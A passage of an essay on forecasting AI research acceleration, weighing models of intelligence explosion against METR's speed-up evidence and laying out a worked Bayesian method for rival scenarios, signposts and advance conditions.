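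METR's report and mathematics both influenced Patel. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want a recipe that works better and can measure whether it does. He thinks AI researchers have made great progress without much new theory, and that persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas can achieve a lot. He cites a friend's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because others had already identified its main idea.

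This is a good argument that AI will find many improvements, but a weaker one that people will have nothing left to do. Somebody still has to choose which recipes are worth an expensive training run. The transformer example also relies on hindsight, because it includes the one combination of old ideas that worked and omits those that didn't.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), one reader says that he uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. Patel does not claim that present AI can automate office work in general. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about the gap between automating AI research and automating other work. Some found it self-evident that AI able to do AI research could do most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field, or would have to wait for real-world experiments. If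 the second group is right, even an intelligence explosion inside the AI companies would reach the rest of the economy only after a delay.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced than Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips, will set off an explosion within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent.

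Erdil doesn't deny that AI speeds up research, but he doubts that the feedback would continue through many more tenfold increases before it died out. That would require *r* in the earlier formula to stay above 1 for a long time, and a speed-up of 2 is little evidence of whether it would. The objection is sound, and METR's figures do not refute it.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2027 offer limited help in telling their views apart. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, which could presumably do both. Seeing both abilities would therefore barely favor either view, though seeing neither would count more against Kokotajlo's.

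### Which models lose ground

The Amdahl's law model has to be split in two before anyone can weigh this evidence. In one version AI can do only a small share of research, so the limit on the speed-up is low, say 1.5, while in the other the limit is ten or more. The table gives invented probabilities, as they might have looked in early 2026, for METR's main finding and for the failure on judgment tasks. It assigns each model a prior probability of 20 percent and leaves out the catch-all.

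| Model | AI raises the pace about 1.7 times | AI designs no useful tests | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 15% | 50% | 24% |
| Fizzle | 10% | 60% | 19% |
| Expanding pie | 10% | 80% | 26% |
| Amdahl's law, high limit | 10% | 80% | 26% |
| Amdahl's law, low limit | 2% | 80% | 5% |

Only the low limit becomes much less probable. The first result favors explosion over the expanding pie by 1.5 to 1, and the second favors the expanding pie by 1.6 to 1, so they almost cancel out. Anyone who heard only one result would get the wrong impression. Even the case against the low limit depends on METR's estimate, and if AI has really raised the pace by a factor of only 1.3, the low limit remains plausible.

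The evidence also counts against a fifth view, that AI is just another software tool and makes no noticeable difference to the pace of research. The speed-up by itself raises the probability of fizzle to about 21 percent, but fizzle ends slightly lower than it started because the failure on judgment tasks is less probable under fizzle than under the expanding pie or Amdahl's law.

Lifland and colleagues reached a much stronger conclusion, partly because they asked a different question. They took their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had raised the pace by 1.7 times by November. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. This procedure chooses among futures within one model, so it cannot make that model less likely than its rivals, even though the model had given the result less than a 4 percent chance. They looked for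 reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

They also made a simpler calculation that doesn't depend on an explosion. If AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, it will reach the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Someone who favors Amdahl's law should dispute that extrapolation, because the failure to design useful tests suggests this skill may be the bottleneck.

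A second measurement of Anthropic's pace, in late 2027, would be more informative than the first. Every model except the low limit is consistent with a rise to two, but their predictions differ more on whether the pace then reaches four or stays at two. METR would again need access to the company's internal data, and it has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could make companies less willing to grant access.

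## How to write a set of rival AI scenarios, with a worked example

Measuring the pace of AI research again in late 2027 will settle little unless people who disagree write down beforehand what result they expect. In 2020 J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting questions, as Agachi and colleagues later did. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives the example of one scenario in which countries quickly control COVID-19 and another in which the pandemic lasts for years and reverses globalization.

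In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) presented this as a way to bring forecasters together with planners, who avoid probabilities. Good questions are not enough, though, because people have also chosen their hypotheses badly and explained away results.

### Eight steps and the mistakes they prevent

1. Make the scenarios exclude one another by a stated date. The UK government's scenarios overlapped, so almost any event could match one of them.
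2. Add a catch-all and give it a probability. Gilbert never considered a meteorite that would explode by itself.
3. Write down the probability of each scenario before writing the stories. After Tetlock's experts had imagined several futures for Canada, their probabilities added up to 158 percent.
4. Have each scenario written or approved by someone who believes it. The *AI 2027* team graded its scenario without a rival forecast, so nobody could tell whether a skeptic would have done better.
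5. Write out the auxiliary assumptions. Both of Gilbert's tests depended on a large meteorite still lying under the crater.
6. Choose signposts with a date, a threshold and a named source, and make sure that they separate the scenarios. Maps of where zebras live could not separate flies from heat, because horseflies like warm places.
7. Record the probability of each signpost under every scenario before anyone knows the result. Newman and Lifland read the same AI revenue in opposite ways, and neither had said beforehand what he would expect if the other were right.
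8. Decide which events will count as an excuse for a failed prediction. The sea urchin researchers changed their explanation each time events contradicted it.

Getting a believer to approve each scenario takes the most cooperation. It is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, as a section of Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology discusses, so a writer who makes up an opponent's probabilities will probably get them wrong. Sometimes the believer has been too vague to quote. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that Anthropic's descriptions of the "powerful AI" it expected left key points unclear. The post supplied more precise criteria, such as automating all or virtually all of AI research, and invited correction if they were wrong. Inviting correction is a reasonable substitute for approval, but Anthropic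 could still say later that it had meant something else.

Once a believer has supplied the probabilities, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that other people keep the model's structure and fill in their own numbers. Two people who do this can find out whether they disagree about which events matter or only about how likely those events are.

Interviews are a good way to find signposts. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Each event had to have at least a 10 percent chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. On average, the best of these gave superforecasters 6.3 percent of the information they would get from knowing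 for certain whether AI would cause extinction, compared with 0.3 percent for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites. But the work was slow, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

The right signposts also depend on the subject. Economic growth can be a good signpost for scenarios about the economy, but *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes in the debate about catastrophe.

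### A survey with three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) already follows much of this procedure. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked how likely each was. They also asked how the US economy would do, both in general and in each of the three cases.

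On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their median forecast for US economic growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.3 percent if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues found that, for the long run, experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Some economists have argued that the speed of improvement is the main source of disagreement.

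The researchers also checked the answers for consistency, and anyone writing scenarios can do the same. Each participant's three probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, and their overall forecast for the economy had to be compatible with their forecasts for the separate cases. When an answer failed a check, the researchers asked the participant to reconsider it.

The survey has no catch-all option. Participants predicted which of three descriptions a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match for the world in 2030. This makes the question easy to settle, but the panel would have to choose one even if none fit well. For example, a future in which AI progress reversed after a war would presumably count as slow progress.

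### Four scenarios for AI research and the economy

The following example has four scenarios for the end of 2029 and two signposts for the end of 2027. Its probabilities are illustrative.

- A: AI research compounds, meaning that each gain in research speed helps to produce the next, and the economy changes fast.
- B: AI research compounds, but the economy lags.
- C: The speed of AI research stays capped, because improvements get too hard to find or people remain a bottleneck.
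- D: None of these.

The scenarios need clear definitions to be mutually exclusive. Suppose research counts as compounding if AI progress at the end of 2029 is more than four times as fast as its historical rate and still accelerating. It counts as capped if progress has leveled off at one to four times that rate. The economy counts as changing fast if US output grows by more than 6 percent in any year up to 2029. Under these definitions, D includes a future in which progress levels off at ten times the historical rate, and one in which a war cuts off the supply of chips and progress nearly stops.

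Signpost 1 is that AI progress in the second half of 2027 runs at four or more times its historical rate. Signpost 2 is that US productivity (output per hour of work) rises by more than 4 percent between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2027.

| Scenario | Prior probability | Signpost 1 occurs | Signpost 2 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: research compounds, economy changes fast | 25% | 70% | 50% |
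| B: research compounds, economy lags | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| C: research speed stays capped | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| D: none of these | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Someone who believes in A might give signpost 2 only a 50 percent chance because the economy could start to change after 2027. Someone who believes in C might still give signpost 1 a 10 percent chance, since progress could briefly exceed the cap or the measurement could be wrong. The figures for D are guesses, as they always are for a catch-all hypothesis.

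Signpost 1 needs a data source and a base period. One possible source is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put its current growth at 15 points a year in August 2026, so a threshold of four times that rate would be 60 points a year. But the current growth may already include some acceleration from AI. If the index had grown by only 10 points a year in the chosen base period, the threshold would be 40. The length of the measurement period also matters. If progress ran at twice the historical rate for nine months and at four times that rate for the next three, the average for the year would be only 2.5 times the historical rate.

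For signpost 2, the source could be the first figure the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for the last quarter of 2027. The economists' survey suggests that 4 percent is a sensible threshold. The median economist expected that, with rapid AI progress, the share of adults in the labor force would fall from 62.6 percent to about 59 percent in five years, or by about 1.1 percent a year. If the adult population grows by 0.5 percent a year, the workforce would shrink by about 0.6 percent a year, and output growth of 3.3 percent would mean that output per worker grows by about 3.9 percent.

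Ordinary technological progress would be unlikely to reach that level. The computer boom of the late 1990s raised growth in total factor productivity, a related measure that also accounts for capital, by only about 0.6 percentage points a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

Both signposts rest on auxiliary assumptions. For signpost 1, the index has to keep measuring ability after AI has mastered most of its tests. For signpost 2, productivity has to rise because of AI, but it can also rise in a recession if companies cut working hours faster than output falls. The writers could therefore agree to ignore signpost 1 if Epoch AI stops updating the index, and signpost 2 if total US output shrinks in 2027. They would have to accept the result if anything else went wrong.

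### Calculating the result

If AI progress passes the threshold but productivity growth doesn't, we multiply each scenario's prior probability by the probability that signpost 1 occurs under that scenario and by the probability that signpost 2 does not. We then divide each scenario's product by the sum of the four products to get its updated probability.

| Scenario | Prior × signpost 1 × no signpost 2 | Product | Share of total |
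|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.0875 | 29% |
| B | 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.1575 | 51% |
| C | 0.40 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0380 | 12% |
| D | 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.0240 | 8% |
| *Total* | | *0.3070* | *100%* |

The total is itself useful, because it is the probability that this combination of results will occur. The same calculation for all four combinations gives:

| Result | Chance of this result | A | B | C | D |
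|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signposts | 11% | 77% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Only signpost 1 | 31% | 29% | 51% | 12% | 8% |
| Only signpost 2 | 8% | 49% | 10% | 23% | 18% |
| Neither | 50% | 7% | 13% | 68% | 11% |

Signpost 1 cannot separate A from B, however dramatic the acceleration is, because it has a 70 percent probability under both, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, or zero bits. If signpost 1 occurs, A and B each rise from 25 percent to about 42. Their probabilities differ only after the productivity figure is known. Slow productivity growth is 1.8 times as probable under B as under A, so B ends at 51 percent and A at 29.

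A single score for each signpost would hide this. On average, signpost 1 reduces the uncertainty about the four scenarios by 0.27 bits and signpost 2 by 0.15 bits. Writers who kept only the higher-scoring signpost would lose signpost 2, which separates A from B, a distinction close to the economists' main disagreement.

Most likely, neither signpost occurs. The probability of C then rises from 40 to 68 percent, which is well short of an exclusion in Platt's sense. A and B together keep about a fifth of the probability, because their believers had said in advance that signpost 1 had a 30 percent chance of not occurring.

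The writers should publish the probabilities of the signposts separately from the priors, because readers will have priors of their own. Suppose a skeptic starts with 80 percent for C, 5 percent each for A and B, and 10 percent for D. If only signpost 1 occurs, the skeptic ends with about 51 percent for C, 21 for B, 16 for D and 12 for A. The skeptic's view has changed a lot in response to the evidence, but the skeptic can still reasonably think C is more likely than not.

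The table also allows a consistency check like the one in the economists' survey. The probability of signpost 2, averaged over the four scenarios, is 19 percent. If the person who chose the priors says 5 percent when asked about productivity growth without any mention of scenarios, some figures in the table don't match what that person believes.

### Correlated signposts

The calculation assumes that the two signposts are independent within each scenario. This is the assumption that fails most often.

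The simplest mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose the writers add a signpost about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, with the same four probabilities as signpost 1, and both occur. Multiplying the probabilities as if the signposts were independent cuts C from 40 percent to less than 2 percent. But if the two measures always rise and fall together, the second signpost adds no information, and C should fall only to about 10 percent. Kokotajlo came close to this mistake when he was reassured that three methods gave similar dates, because he had chosen the assumptions for all three.

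Signposts can also depend on each other in only one scenario. Under A, the economy changes because research speeds up, so a productivity boom is more likely if research has already sped up. For example, signpost 2 might have a 65 percent chance under A if signpost 1 occurs and 15 percent if it doesn't. Its overall chance under A is still 50 percent (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.15). The other scenarios stay as they were.

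| Result | A if independent | A if correlated | B if independent | B if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only signpost 1 | 29% | 22% | 51% | 56% |
| Neither | 7% | 12% | 13% | 13% |

If research speeds up but productivity growth stays slow, that result now counts more heavily against A, because people who believe in A expected faster research to raise productivity. Slow productivity growth then favors B over A by 90 to 35, or about 2.6 to 1. If research doesn't speed up, slow productivity growth favors B by only 90 to 85, because people who believe in A would no longer expect a boom by then. Signpost 1 still can't separate A from B by itself, but its result determines how well signpost 2 can.

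Writers can deal with this by asking for three probabilities under each scenario instead of two: the chance of signpost 1, the chance of signpost 2 if signpost 1 occurs, and the chance of signpost 2 if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues' branching questions have this form. The method soon becomes laborious, since five signposts would need 31 probabilities for each scenario. A few signposts that measure different things are therefore better than a long list.

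### Conditions stated in advance

Several people have said publicly what would change their minds about AI, though rarely with numbers. Narayanan did so in April 2025 in a conversation with Cotra, published as Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He thought AI would have to learn many tasks by doing them in real organizations, where mistakes are costly, and that this would limit the speed of progress. Cotra suggested three things that would count against this view, and he agreed:

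- an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send email and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it
- records from inside AI companies showing that staff were letting AI make decisions across many areas, including purchases and large payments

Narayanan himself suggested another condition, that developers teach an AI a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory. His example was drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. These conditions are much more useful than a promise to keep an open mind. The one about the assistant even had a deadline, the end of 2026. But Narayanan didn't say how often the assistant could fail or who would judge it, so people can still argue about whether any product on sale then qualifies.

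The assistant's arrival would also be stronger evidence than its absence. Cotra worried that companies would put most of their effort into using AI for AI research and build a great assistant only later, when it would be easy. Its absence would then fit both views. Suppose Narayanan had given the assistant a 10 percent chance of appearing in time and Cotra had given it 30 percent. Its arrival would favor Cotra by 3 to 1, but its absence would favor Narayanan by only 90 to 70.

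Narayanan doubts that yes-or-no questions are enough. He thinks his speed-limit claim is testable but not precise enough for a site like Metaculus. He would rather collect many indicators for each worldview and have people judge which worldview fits better. This would catch evidence that a narrow question misses, but it lets the judges decide afterward what the evidence means. A compromise is to appoint a panel that both sides accept and have each side predict its verdict, much as Karger and colleagues did with their best-match rule.

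Narayanan also gave two conditions for changing policy. Cotra asked what should happen if a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred controls on the materials, but could see a case for some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the technology from attackers. The second condition would fail if freely downloadable models were nearly as good as the best ones. A government could write both conditions into a plan before anyone runs the trial.

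Some other published conditions take longer to test, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's about strong AGI. Others are narrower, such as Christiano's about the Olympiad gold medal, though he did attach numbers to his.

People can also declare in advance that a signpost is not evidence for or against any scenario. A comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes a critic named Witkin, who was asked how far METR's graph of task lengths should change people's views. He answered that "the proper update is zero." That means a likelihood ratio of 1 whichever way the graph moves, so anyone who holds this position cannot later cite a flattening of the graph as evidence that AI progress has stalled.

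### Private and gamed measures

The best evidence about research speed is inside AI companies, and the public figures can differ widely. In August 2026, Kokotajlo needed to estimate how much AI was speeding up coding at the leading companies. A METR study had found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April had given an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2, relying partly on another researcher's private estimate. If a signpost had been defined only as AI making coding at least three times as fast, believers in A could have cited a source to say it had been met, and believers in C could have cited another to say it hadn't.

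The writers should therefore name one source for the signpost and state what happens if that source disappears. For example, they could use an outside assessment like METR's if the company allows another one, and the public index if it doesn't, with separate probabilities for each. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that information about the latest trends in AI's abilities should flow quickly from companies to the public. A law requiring this would help people tell all four scenarios apart.

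A measure can also stop tracking what the writers chose it to track. Cotra discussed a milestone proposed by Steve Newman, the share of problems on the software site GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve a certain kind of problem, programmers will use it for every problem of that kind. The problems that remain open will be those AI can't solve, so AI could appear to be stuck while it kept improving.

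Companies also have reasons to influence a well-known measure. They can train models for the benchmarks in an index, which would make signpost 1 occur too easily. Announcing in advance which tests will count makes this easier, so Epoch AI or METR could keep some of the test questions secret until the end of 2027. If a safety rule takes effect at a certain research speed, companies also have a reason to underreport their speed.

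Sometimes the writers choose a poor measure. The survey that the AI Futures Project used to measure public concern about AI showed no increase by August. Its forecasters thought AI had clearly become a bigger issue, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may well be right, but anyone can find a more favorable measure after a forecast misses, so this one should still count as a miss, and the new measure should apply only to the next forecast.

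### Forecasts that change policy

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because governments may act on it. The AI Futures Project published a plan for delaying superintelligence in July 2026 and proposals for regulating American companies in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. If senators believed him and slowed AI development, his predictions could fail as a result. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as Narayanan feared *AI 2027* might do by encouraging an arms race.

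Until August, the project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a government slowdown. Its written method implied that they did, but some forecasters had assumed that they did not. The forecasters then decided that all their dates would apply only if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. This removes the ambiguity but creates a very broad excuse for missed dates, since almost any new rule slows development a little.

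The writers of the four scenarios could define the excuse more narrowly. For example, they could agree to count a slowdown only if a law or treaty delays a leading company's largest training run by at least three months. Without a slowdown, they would use the original probabilities for signpost 1, and its failure would favor C over A by 90 to 30, or 3 to 1. With a slowdown, they might give signpost 1 a 10 percent chance under A and 5 percent under C. Its failure would then favor C by only 95 to 90, which is almost no evidence. The slowdown would excuse believers in A for the failed signpost, but they couldn't claim that events had proved them right.

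### Evidence that comes too late

The first productivity figure for the end of 2027 will not appear until early 2028, and statisticians may revise it later. This delay would matter more if, as Cotra worries, AI companies used AI mainly to improve AI, and the rest of the economy looked ordinary until very capable systems reached it all at once. Governments might then have little time left to respond by the time signpost 2 occurred.

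The most informative signs can be the least useful for planning. The highest-scoring question in the study by McCaslin and colleagues asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the authorities would respond ineffectively. People would learn a great deal about the risk of extinction from such an event, but a government that waited for it would act too late. Narayanan replied to a similar concern that if no warning comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things.

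Planners can avoid some of the delay by asking which scenarios call for the same decision. If research compounds, governments will want inspectors who understand AI research whether or not the economy lags, so they don't have to wait for the productivity figure before hiring them. For that decision, scenarios A and B count as one, with a combined probability of 50 percent at the start, 83 percent if signpost 1 occurs and 26 percent if it doesn't.

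The government may not be able to wait for signpost 1 either. If hiring and training inspectors takes a year, and it wants them at work by the end of 2027, it has to begin at the end of 2026, when the probability is still 50 percent. It can then use the signposts only to decide whether to expand the program or wind it down.
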